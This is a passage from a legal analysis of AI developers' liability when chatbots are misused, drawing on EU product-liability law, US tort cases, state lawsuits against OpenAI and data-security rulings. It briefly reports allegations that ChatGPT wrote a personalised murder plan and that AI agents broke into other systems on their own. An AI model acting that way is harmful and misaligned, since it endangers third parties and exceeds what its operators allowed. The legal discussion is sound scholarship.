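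Many cases fall between secrecy and publication. A researcher may report a jailbreak privately to one developer, several developers may exchange findings under a confidentiality agreement, or users may share a method in a closed chat group. Under Tesauro's test, the exchanged findings would probably be accessible to the developers in the agreement but not to others. The chat group is a harder case because a developer looking for jailbreaks could perhaps have joined it. Language matters less than it did in 1997, since anyone can now translate a Chinese paper in seconds.

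Accessibility also affects whether developers have reason to share what they find. If a developer publishes a new kind of jailbreak, it becomes a known risk for the whole industry. If the developer keeps it secret, competitors keep their defence, but their users remain unprotected. The developer that found the jailbreak loses the defence either way, so the law does not reward it for secrecy, but other developers have a reason not to join an exchange of findings.

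### What changes on 9 December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 Directive for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December. Since the old Directive covers products placed on the market before 9 December, neither would have covered a product launched on that day, and a correction in May 2026 closed the gap. A new model released in 2027 clearly comes under the new rules. It is less clear whether they apply when a developer makes a large update to a chatbot launched years earlier. The Directive restarts the ten-year limit on claims when a product is substantially modified, which suggests treating the result as a new product, but its articles do not say so outright.

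Software is now expressly a product, whether customers pay for it or get it free. The exception is free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A European claimant therefore does not have to argue that a chatbot is a product, a question still unsettled in America.

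However, not every victim of misuse can claim. The Directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but only for natural persons, and it excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. The family of someone killed with a chatbot's help could sue, but a company could not sue if an AI-assisted hacker destroyed its files. The Directive also does not list money lost to a scam as a form of damage it covers.

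The scientific-knowledge defence still requires the producer to prove that existing knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product reached the market, but it now adds "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". The European Parliament and Council define control to include the mere ability to supply updates. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers has that ability for as long as the service exists. Read literally, the definition also covers a downloaded model if the developer can offer a corrected version, even though it cannot make anyone install it.

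Suppose a developer releases a model in January, a researcher publishes a new kind of jailbreak on 1 June, and an attacker uses it on 3 June. Under the 1985 Directive, the defence depends on the knowledge available in January, so it might succeed. Under the new Directive, it should fail, because the developer still controls the model in June, when the jailbreak is public. The new Directive gives no grace period for repairs. The developer could point to the word "or" and argue that proof about January is enough, but because knowledge rarely shrinks, that reading would give the added words almost no effect.

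The rule on missing updates concerns a separate defence, under which a producer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. The 2024 Directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, or from a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety", and the cause is within the manufacturer's control. This wording covers more than security updates and would include retraining a classifier that no longer stops requests for help with weapons. The producer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect.

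A product is not defective merely because a better one exists. The 1985 Directive applied this rule only to better products that came later, whereas the new Directive also covers better products and updates that were already available. A claimant therefore cannot win merely by showing that a competitor had stronger safeguards on the day of the attack, though a court can still weigh the comparison alongside the other circumstances. A company that sells a classifier as a separate safety product may find it harder to defend itself, because if a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", the court must take into account any failure to do so.

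The new Directive also helps claimants get evidence. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets are protected. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The defendant can rebut each presumption. Claimants could use these rules to obtain a developer's red-team reports and logs of earlier jailbreaks, which would show whether the attack was new to the developer. They could not use them to obtain a rival developer's files, because the duty of disclosure applies only to the parties to the case.

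Under the Directive, a court cannot reduce a developer's liability on the ground that a third party, such as the person who misused the model, also contributed to the damage. This rule carries over from Article 8 of the 1985 Directive, but it matters more for chatbots than for products such as mineral water. The victim must still prove that a defect helped to cause the injury, so the developer can argue that the attacker would have found the same facts elsewhere. A court can also reduce the compensation if the injured person was at fault, which might apply to users who jailbreak a chatbot and hurt themselves.

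### National opt-outs and late laws

Each state has to write the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. It generally may not offer more or less protection than the Directive, but the scientific-knowledge defence is an exception. A state that already holds producers liable for undiscoverable defects may continue to do so if it notifies the Commission by the same date. A state that wants to introduce such liability may do so only for specific categories of products and must justify it in the public interest. It must also normally wait six months after notifying the Commission. A government could try to remove the defence for AI models in this way.

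Most of the states whose plans are known have kept the defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that Hungary limits the defence for medicines and that Germany keeps an exception for genetically engineered products. According to the *PLD implementation tracker*, the Dutch government saw no indication that excluding the defence would be desirable. Finland's draft leaves it out, as its existing law does. Unlike a German victim, a Finnish victim of a jailbreak would therefore not need to argue about known risks.

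States also differ on evidence. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft lets courts order a defendant to compile new documents from existing information, such as a summary of all earlier jailbreaks of the same kind. Finland's draft would only let courts decide how a party presents existing evidence. Finland and Sweden also propose a lower threshold for the presumptions that help claimants in cases about complex products, and Reed Smith questions whether the Directive allows that.

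Many states will be late. By Reed Smith's count in the summer of 2026, Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished, twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany has since passed its law. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced a parliamentary vote for 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) confirmed the law's passage that week. The law covers apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

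The delay matters because the Directive does not apply directly. Until Austria acts, someone injured there with a chatbot's help would have to sue under the old statute. Austrian judges must interpret that statute in line with the new Directive, but only as far as the statute's wording allows.

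## American courts: industry custom, feasible design and misuse by others

American law has no single counterpart to the European scientific-knowledge defence. Each state has its own rules on negligence and defective products, and judges made many of them while deciding accident cases. One such case, about two tugboats, limits how far a firm can defend itself by showing that its competitors did the same.

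### Tugs without working radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale caught them off New Jersey. Each tug lost a barge. The weather bureau had broadcast two forecasts on the day the tugs approached the Delaware Breakwater, their last good shelter. The evening forecast predicted winds "fresh to strong", but neither crew heard it. The only radios on board were the masters' personal sets, kept partly as toys, and neither worked.

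In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held a tug owner liable for not providing working radios, even though only one towing line supplied its tugs with them. He accepted that reasonable care is usually the care that most people take, but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts have the final say on what care requires. A suitable radio cost little and was reliable if maintained. It would also have changed the outcome. Four other tows had taken shelter after the milder morning forecast, and the master of the *Montrose*, one of the tugs, testified that he would have done so too if he had heard the evening one.

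Lawyers often cite the case for the rule that following even a universal practice is no defence. Hand did say that, but he did not need to, because some tugs had radios and so there was no universal practice. He wrote that where some firms have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others too slack. This narrower reasoning is enough for many AI cases. If one developer searched whole accounts for signs of a planned attack and its competitors did not, the competitors could not defend themselves by showing that they were in the majority.

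They could argue that the safeguard was not available, because a competitor's secret classifier, unlike a radio, is not for sale. Causation is also harder to show than it was for the tugs. A forecast would have gone straight to a captain who could turn for shelter. A warning about Phoenix Ikner's account would have had to reach a reviewer at OpenAI who took it seriously and called the police, and the police would have had to act in time.

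### Weighing a classifier's cost against the risk

In 1947, Hand gave a test for when a precaution is too burdensome to require, a question he had left open in 1932. The case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Under the test, a firm that fails to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so in practice one compares the burden with the reduction in expected loss.

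Suppose a developer has no output classifier for questions about weapons. Running one would cost $2 million a year and wrongly block a million useful answers, each worth a dollar, so the burden is $3 million. Without the classifier, there is a 2% chance each year that a user commits an attack with the chatbot's help and causes losses of $400 million, so the expected loss is $8 million. If the classifier would halve that chance, it would reduce the expected loss by $4 million. That is more than the burden, so the developer is negligent if it leaves the classifier out. If the classifier wrongly blocked three million answers, the burden would rise to $5 million and the developer could reasonably do without it.

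A developer can also lack the best available safeguards without being negligent. Once it has the first classifier, the remaining expected loss is $4 million a year. A better version that stopped a tenth of the remaining attacks would save $400,000 a year, and might well cost more than that.

The formula's weak point is P, the yearly chance of an attack, because there are too few past attacks to tell whether it is 2% or 0.2%. At 0.2%, the first classifier would save $400,000, far less than its cost. Jurors usually hear an instruction about reasonable care and never see the formula, but it is still useful for showing which facts matter, including the false refusal rate.

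### What was feasible in March 1973

In May 1973 Samuel Bailey's fishing boat struck a partly submerged tree stump. The impact threw him into the water, the boat circled back with its motor running, and the propeller killed him. His family sued the seller in strict liability, arguing that the boat should have had a kill switch, a device with a cord that stops the motor when the driver falls out. The seller replied that nobody could buy a kill switch in March 1973, when it assembled and sold the boat.

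A lower appeals court thought this evidence showed only how careful the seller had been, which does not matter in strict liability. Justice McGee, writing for the Texas Supreme Court in *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey* (1980), disagreed. He distinguished custom from the state of the art, which he defined as the technological environment at the time of manufacture, including scientific knowledge, economic feasibility and the practicalities of putting a design to use. The state of the art matters even in strict liability, because a jury deciding whether a product was defective will want to know whether a safer design was feasible.

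The evidence was mixed. Racing boats had used homemade cut-off switches for thirty years. George Horton began developing a simple switch, the "Quick Kill", in November 1972, and testified that it required no technical breakthrough. But he kept the idea to himself until he obtained a patent in 1974, and other witnesses knew of no kill switch on sale before then. The jury found that the boat was not defective, and the Supreme Court upheld the judgment for the seller.

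McGee treats feasibility as a matter of degree. A claimant's best evidence is that someone was already using the safer design, but evidence that people knew of it or could have developed it also helps. The seller can respond by showing that the design would have taken time to introduce, cost much more or made the product less useful, and does not have to prove that it was impossible. Joshi's lawyers would therefore do best to find a developer that in April 2025 was already tracking warning signs across conversations.

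In a separate opinion in *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey*, a judge objected that a manufacturer could easily and cheaply have fitted a kill switch when it built the boat. On this view, shops had no kill switches because of the boat industry's own practice, which was not a real limit on feasibility. The objection is stronger for AI than for boats because developers seldom sell their safeguards. If absence from the market counts against feasibility, an industry can use its own neglect of a safeguard as a defence. A court would do better to ask what the developer could have built itself with the knowledge available at the time, and at what cost.

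McGee also noted that the Baileys had shown the jury that the seller now fitted kill switches itself. Federal courts do not admit evidence of later improvements to prove negligence or a defect, but they can admit it if the defendant disputes that the improvement was feasible. If a developer added a safeguard a few months after the harm, arguing that the safeguard had been infeasible could therefore let the jury hear about the addition.

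### Dangers that nobody knew about

The tug and boat cases concerned ways of avoiding a known danger. American courts have mostly dealt with unknown dangers in suits over missing warnings. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), people made ill by asbestos, and relatives of some who had died, sued its manufacturers for failing to warn them. The manufacturers replied that nobody could have known of the danger at the time. The New Jersey Supreme Court did not allow this defence. It reasoned that manufacturers can spread the cost of injuries through their prices, and that liability gives them a reason to invest in safety research. It also doubted that a jury could sensibly determine what science might have discovered decades earlier.

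Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle*, the same court retreated. Carol Feldman's teeth had turned grey after she took an antibiotic as a small child. The court held that a drug company is responsible for a danger only if knowledge of it was reasonably available when the company distributed the drug. The company must keep up with its field as an expert would, and it has to prove that the knowledge was not available. The court confined *Beshada* to the circumstances of that case without overruling it.

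*Feldman* is close to the European defence, which also presumes an expert producer and puts the burden of proof on it. If a court applied the reasoning of *Beshada* to chatbots, a developer would be liable even for the first jailbreak of an entirely new kind. Under *Feldman*, it might escape liability for that jailbreak but would have to react once the method became known. Warnings are of limited use against misuse. They can protect a user from the product, but an on-screen warning would not have protected anyone at Florida State University from a user who wanted to kill. Claimants in misuse cases therefore depend mainly on arguments about design.

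### Alternative designs and statutory presumptions

In 1998 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that restates the law, changed its definition of a design defect. Under its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The claimant does not have to build a prototype or find a manufacturer that used the alternative. Expert testimony that manufacturers could practically have adopted it may be enough.

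Ausness's *Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!* gives the example of the Wright brothers' first airplane, which had no seats, brakes or landing gear. It was very dangerous, but a claimant in 1903 would have struggled to describe a safer machine that could still fly. Similarly, a claimant who calls a chatbot defective under this test has to describe a version that would have been safer and almost as useful, not just show that experts can jailbreak it.

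States differ on whether to require this proof. Texas does, according to CLM's *Texas Product Liability Resources*, and the claimant must also show that the defect was a producing cause of the injury. Florida's Supreme Court declined to require it in 2015, which helps Joshi. But a Florida statute requires the jury in a design case to consider the state of the art at the time of manufacture, not at the time of the injury. The date of manufacture is clear for a boat, but the parties would have to argue over it for a chatbot that its developer keeps retraining.

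Indiana's statute presumes that a product was not defective, and its manufacturer not negligent, if the product conformed to the "generally recognized state of the art" in safety when it was designed, made, packaged and labelled. Complying with applicable government standards creates the same presumption. The claimant can rebut it, so it protects manufacturers less than the safe harbours that some proposals would give to developers with a private certifier's approval. New Jersey went further in 1987. With some exceptions, a manufacturer there is not liable for a design if no practical and technically feasible alternative would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function.

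A developer relying on Indiana's presumption would first have to show that a generally recognised state of the art in misuse safeguards exists, and then that its own safeguards conformed to it. An accepted benchmark would help with both. Without one, the developer would have only its own experts' opinion, and the claimant's experts could say that the field has not agreed on a state of the art. The developer would also have to accept that its chatbot is a product, because Indiana's act does not cover transactions that are mainly for a service. In Florida, OpenAI has taken the position that its chatbot is not a product.

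### When a user commits the crime

Misuse cases differ from the tug and boat cases because a criminal always comes between the missing safeguard and the loss. American courts often hold that another person's deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, so the firm whose product the criminal used is not liable. The main exception is a crime that the firm should have foreseen and guarded against. Three cases outside AI show where courts may draw that line.

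After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the building's owner sued companies that made the kind of fertilizer the bombers had used, arguing that an additive would have made it harder to detonate. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit. The court reasoned that the bombers had turned the fertilizer into a different product, and that a handful of earlier incidents over several decades did not make such an attack legally foreseeable.

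The families of people killed on 11 September 2001 had more success against Boeing. They alleged that weak cockpit doors had let the hijackers take control. In 2003 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the claim, reasoning that Boeing should have foreseen, when it designed the doors, that an intruder might seize the cockpit.

In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a shop had sold a rifle to a drunk man who then shot his former girlfriend. Florida's Supreme Court held that a seller can be liable if it sells a gun to a buyer it knows is intoxicated.

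OpenAI can compare ChatGPT to fertilizer, but the comparison is weaker for misuse safeguards than for the model as a whole. Millions of people use the model for ordinary purposes, and only a criminal turns its answers into an attack. Refusal training and classifiers, however, exist to stop people with bad intentions, as a cockpit door does. A developer that hires red teams to ask for help with weapons can hardly claim that it did not foresee such requests. AI-assisted attacks would also weaken the argument that succeeded for the fertilizer companies, because each attack makes the next one more foreseeable.

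The rifle case raises the separate issue of what the seller knew about the particular buyer. Joshi's lawyers can argue that months of messages gave OpenAI far more information about Ikner than a shop assistant gets at a counter. OpenAI can reply that the shop assistant saw the customer, whereas no employee read the chats. A court would have to decide whether a company knows what its computers have processed. If it does not, a developer could improve its legal position by never reviewing chats, a strange result for a law meant to encourage care. Under a more sensible rule, the court would ask whether reasonable monitoring would have brought the messages to somebody's attention, which depends on what monitoring was feasible.

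The facts of each conversation will matter too. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports OpenAI's argument that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. This argument fits a question about when a student union is busiest better than it fits the allegations in a suit described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. The suit alleges that ChatGPT wrote a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband and getting away with it. If that is true, the chatbot did more than supply facts, and its developer would find it harder to blame the user alone.

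### Strict liability and the defence of negligence

Most of these rules require a court to work out what better safeguards would have looked like. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would avoid this by treating advanced AI like blasting with dynamite or handling nuclear waste. People who do these things are liable for the harm they cause however careful they were, because care cannot remove the danger. Porcaro argues that advanced AI is similar, since developers themselves describe a technology whose guardrails will always be imperfect. Judges and juries would no longer have to decipher the latest research, and the prospect of paying damages would push developers to improve their safeguards. Porcaro admits that courts have traditionally reserved this kind of liability for risks of physical injury and property damage, so it might not cover stolen data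 or a scam.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, one of two model bills the nonprofit published in July 2026 for state legislatures, would apply this kind of liability to the worst cases. A developer would have to pay, regardless of fault or how advanced its safeguards were, if its model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The two deaths in the Florida shooting would be far below the threshold. However, the bill adds up the deaths that one developer's models cause over twelve months, so many small attacks could together reach it.

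The companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would declare advanced AI models to be products. It keeps the state of the art as one factor in deciding whether a model was defective, so courts would consider how far the technology had advanced when the developer acted. A developer that had reached that level could still lose if its model fell short of practices listed in the bill. These include refusals and output filters that are "reasonably robust" against foreseeable jailbreaks, and red-teaming by people with enough independence, expertise, time and access. The bill would also put the rule from the tug case into statute, so compliance with industry practice would not by itself defeat liability.

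The bill does not specify how robust safeguards must be to count as reasonable. If experts could defeat every developer's safeguards within a day, one court might find even the best of them inadequate, while another might find that no developer could reasonably have done better. The bill is clearer about evidence, because developers would have to keep their red-team results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer failed to produce these records, the court could assume that the facts they would have covered were unfavorable to the developer.

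Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives a qualified defence of negligence against proposals of this kind, partly because negligence takes better account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to people other than the firm. In the second version of the classifier example, the classifier wrongly blocks three million useful answers, so it costs $5 million in all and saves $4 million. Suppose the developer earns only ten cents from each dollar's worth of answers, and users get the rest. A strictly liable developer would install the classifier, because its own cost of $2.3 million is less than the $4 million it would save in damages. But users would lose another $2.7 million, which brings the total cost above the savings. In a negligence case, the jury can count the users' whole loss.

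But under a negligence rule, if the developer in the same example reasonably leaves the classifier out, it owes the victims nothing, and they bear the expected loss of $8 million a year. The argument from lost benefits is also weaker for some subjects. Many hunters ask about shotguns, but few people legitimately need instructions for making a virus more dangerous, so blocking those instructions does users little harm. There is a good case for strict liability where misuse could kill hundreds of people, and for a test of reasonableness elsewhere. The institute's two bills together come close to that division.

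Ramakrishnan would also make negligence law easier for victims to use. If a model behaved in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, the claimant could go before a jury without further evidence of carelessness. For example, a claimant who proved that a chatbot had written a murder plan could reach the jury without an expert on classifiers. The developer could still tell the jury that nobody knew how to build a safer model, but it could no longer win before trial just because the claimant lacked access to its files.

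Under either form of liability, the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, which Ramakrishnan considers especially disturbing. A red-team report that finds a weakness is useful to the public, but claimants' lawyers can also use it against the developer. Ramakrishnan concludes that governments or neutral experts need powers to check developers' work in advance. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, several US senators from both parties have nonetheless called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for the models' misuse.

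### The suits so far

The most informative ruling on a chatbot's design came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about the app Character A.I. A mother alleged that the app had contributed to her teenage son's suicide, and that it lacked age checks, a way to report harmful exchanges and a way to exclude indecent content. The judge let claims about such features go ahead, but distinguished them from complaints about the ideas and expressions in the chatbot's messages. She did not have to compare the app with its competitors, because a court assumes at that stage that the allegations are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury could make the comparison. Since the ruling, claimants in misuse cases have had good reason to focus more on missing monitoring and classifiers than on the words of a chatbot's answer.

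Law360 reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three of the Florida State University cases at the same early stage, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, much less a defective one. If the court agrees, it will not consider the measures that Joshi's lawyers call feasible.

Florida itself sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The ten counts include negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and unfair trade practices, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The state alleges that the defendants failed to put safeguards into ChatGPT, and cites the university shooting. OpenAI replied that it had "industry leading" protections for minors, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. That reply compares OpenAI with its competitors, but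 it does not cover adults such as those who allegedly used ChatGPT to plan attacks. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, the state asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

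Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The main charge is deception, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI called its products safe even though users could easily get around some guardrails and the company had rushed releases without enough testing. They want penalties, damages and court orders to strengthen the protections (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). Texas brought a similar consumer-protection suit the same month (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

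For a deception claim, the states can compare ChatGPT with OpenAI's own statements about it, and need not find a competitor with better safeguards. State consumer-protection laws forbid misleading claims about a product, as does the federal law that the Federal Trade Commission applies to data security. OpenAI has again compared itself with the industry, saying in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) that "many other AI products lack" its age-specific protections. Even if true, this would not answer the charge that the company promised more safety than it delivered, and the states could test this claim too.

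Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the suits may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states say it is far from clear that this version is any less dangerous, and the watchdog Common Sense Media has found that some of its protections do not work as intended. As with the kill switches, the states could cite the August version as evidence that stronger protections were feasible earlier, while OpenAI could say that the version was not ready earlier. In mid-October, Bernard and Hendrix expected nine state courts, including Florida's, to consider many of the same claims in parallel, so the courts may reach different answers.

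On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco to block their development of AI models, as CBS News reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* mostly concerns AI agents that allegedly broke into other systems on their own, but it also cites the danger that the technology will enable cyberattacks and bioweapons. The nonprofits say there is no reliable method of controlling the systems. They accuse all five developers of the same failure, so they do not hold up one as a model for the rest. The suit is at its earliest stage. If it reaches a decision on the merits, the defendants will gain little by showing that each is as careful as the others. The nonprofits will have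 difficulty too, because by their own account the missing method does not yet exist, and the tugs' owner would not have been liable for lacking a radio that had not been invented.

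## Data security law: judging defences after an attacker gets through

Data security law is the closest precedent for AI misuse because its courts and regulators regularly have to decide whether defences were good enough even though an attacker got through. Unlike the storm in the tugboat case, which would have been just as strong whatever equipment the tugs carried, hackers study a company's defences and try another method when one fails. Users who want to get around a chatbot's safeguards do the same. No company network or chatbot has a complete defence against such attackers.

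### State of the art as one factor among several

Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to protect the personal data they process with "appropriate technical and organisational measures". In choosing these measures, they must take into account the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purpose of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. The article is useful here as a model, but it does not oblige AI developers to prevent misuse in general, because it protects personal data and not the victims of a shooting.

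Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, and the state of the art is only one of the factors in deciding what is appropriate. A village sports club can do without the monitoring that a bank needs, even if the bank's system is the best available. A hospital would struggle to justify leaving out a cheap and effective measure.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, tried to describe the state of the art for small businesses in *Reinforcing trust and security in the area of electronic communications* (2018). It equates the phrase with the most recent stage of technological development, and counts staff time as well as money among the costs. ENISA admits that the definition is hard to apply, because it is not always clear how much protection a technology offers, and protection that works today may fail later. Several encryption methods that were once standard have since proved weak.

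ENISA's practical advice is more conservative than its definition. ENISA describes "well-established" practices and grades them by risk, based on the likelihood of a threat and the severity of its impact. Every system needs at least a username and password, while two-factor authentication is for high-risk systems. ENISA adds that it does not claim to prescribe the state of the art with this list. The grading would suit AI safeguards better than the definition would, because it follows the German principle that greater possible damage requires more protection.

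### The hacked revenue agency

In July 2019 Bulgarian media revealed that hackers had broken into the National Revenue Agency's computers and that personal data on more than six million people had appeared online. Several hundred of them sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared criminals might use her data to blackmail, assault or kidnap her. A Sofia court dismissed her claim, partly because outsiders had carried out the attack and partly because she had not proved that the agency had neglected its security. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to judge such a case.

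In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the CJEU held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the defences were inadequate. The case note *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024) calls this the first judgment specifically on the GDPR's security requirements. The GDPR's system is meant to manage risk rather than eliminate it. The Court also pointed out that organisations must be able to demonstrate that their measures comply, which would make no sense if every breach were automatically a violation.

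But the organisation has to prove that its measures were appropriate, so the Sofia court was wrong to put the burden of proof on the victim. The CJEU reasoned that victims' right to compensation would lose much of its effect if they had to prove that the measures were inadequate. It also held that the involvement of criminals does not in itself excuse the organisation. An organisation whose neglect made the attack possible is still responsible unless it proves that the neglect did not cause the victim's loss.

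A national court must judge the measures in two stages. It first identifies the risks, including how likely and how severe they are, and then asks whether the measures were appropriate to those risks, given the state of the art, the cost and the other factors in Article 32. The organisation has some discretion in choosing measures, but the court must look beyond the organisation's intentions and examine what the measures were, how they were applied and what effect they had in practice.

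The Court also held that a judge may not treat an expert's report as automatic proof that security was appropriate, and need not commission one in every case. A report may be unnecessary if an independent public authority has recently reviewed the security.

If a similar rule applied to misuse safeguards, a jailbreak alone would not make OpenAI liable in the Florida case, but OpenAI would have to prove that its safeguards were appropriate. This division is sensible because OpenAI has the test results and the logs. However, the CJEU left the hardest part to national courts. It did not decide whether the Bulgarian agency's measures were good enough, and it gave no method for establishing what the state of the art was in July 2019.

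### What regulators find missing

Regulators have to be more specific when they impose a fine. The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, fined the software company Miljödata 1.8 million kronor on 22 September 2026. Miljödata handles sick leave and rehabilitation records for employers, and an attack in August 2025 exposed data on about 2.2 million people. According to *Swedish regulator fines Miljödata SEK 1.8 million over security shortcomings* (Rijo, 2026), IMY found that the company had failed to check new software properly and had no automated real-time monitoring.

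The attacker got in through a component that Miljödata had installed about a week earlier. It was an outdated version with a critical flaw, and information about the flaw had been on the vendor's website for more than a year. Miljödata replied that it had no reason to suspect an expensive product from a reputable supplier. The attacker then spent three days moving between servers. The company had two-factor authentication, separate accounts for different roles and a tool for detecting attacks on its machines. But its monitoring mainly checked that its services were running, so nobody noticed the intruder until the services began to fail.

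A checklist that covered only whether Miljödata had monitoring would not have revealed the problem. The same could happen with a chatbot whose developer logs every conversation to measure traffic but never searches the logs for planned attacks. The fine was small, at less than one krona per person affected, and a company might find it cheaper to risk such a fine than to pay for round-the-clock monitoring.

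French fines have been larger. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined two telecoms companies, Free Mobile and Free, a total of €42 million after an attacker reached data on 24 million subscriber contracts. It faulted them for weak authentication on employees' remote-work connections and ineffective detection of abnormal behaviour (CNIL, *Data breach*, 2026). The total also covers other violations, such as an incomplete warning to customers. In November 2026, the CNIL fined another company €5 million for storing customers' passwords in plain text and keeping data for years (Holzhofer, *5 Mio. Euro Bußgeld gegen Unternehmen*, 2026).

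All these companies lacked basic measures, so the decisions make the minimum fairly clear. They do not help a company that has those measures and wants to know whether it needs the newest ones. AI regulators could expect the same pattern. They could easily fault a developer that had no output classifier for questions about biological weapons, but would find it much harder to decide which of two classifiers was good enough.

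### Fair notice for a hotel company

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 32. Since 2005, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has instead used a law against "unfair or deceptive" business practices to bring cases against companies with weak data security. Most settled, but the hotel company Wyndham contested its case, arguing that nobody had told it which security measures the law required.

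Hackers had broken into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that they took payment card details from more than 619,000 people, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. Wyndham had allegedly let hotels store card details in readable text, and at one hotel the username and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the company that made the system. Wyndham also allegedly failed to look for the malicious software from the first attack, which the hackers used again in the second.

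The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument about notice in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). A practice is unfair under the statute if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The judges read this as a weighing of costs and benefits, much like Learned Hand's formula. They accepted that some cases would be borderline, but held that a company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful.

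Wyndham's case was not borderline, because the FTC alleged that it had no firewalls at critical points in its network, not just weak ones. The Third Circuit added that after the second attack, Wyndham certainly knew that a court might find its security inadequate. The FTC had also published a guidebook in 2007 that advised against many of the alleged practices. Though not binding, the guidebook could have helped Wyndham see the problem in advance. The court did not decide whether Wyndham had broken the law.

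A developer could therefore have fair notice of a duty to take reasonable care over misuse even if no law listed the safeguards. Its legal position would weaken each time users succeeded with a misuse method it had already seen. Regulators could strengthen that notice by publishing guidance before they sue. However, the court relied partly on the statute being civil and regulating economic activity, and it noted that severe penalties may call for stricter review, so an AI law with very large fines might need clearer wording.

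### An order nobody could enforce

The FTC had less success with LabMD, a medical laboratory. LimeWire, a file-sharing program that was on the billing manager's computer against company policy, had exposed a file of consumers' personal information. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a comprehensive security program "reasonably designed" to protect such information. In *LabMD v Fed Trade Commission* (2018), another federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, cancelled the order. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had been negligent, and objected only to the order's wording.

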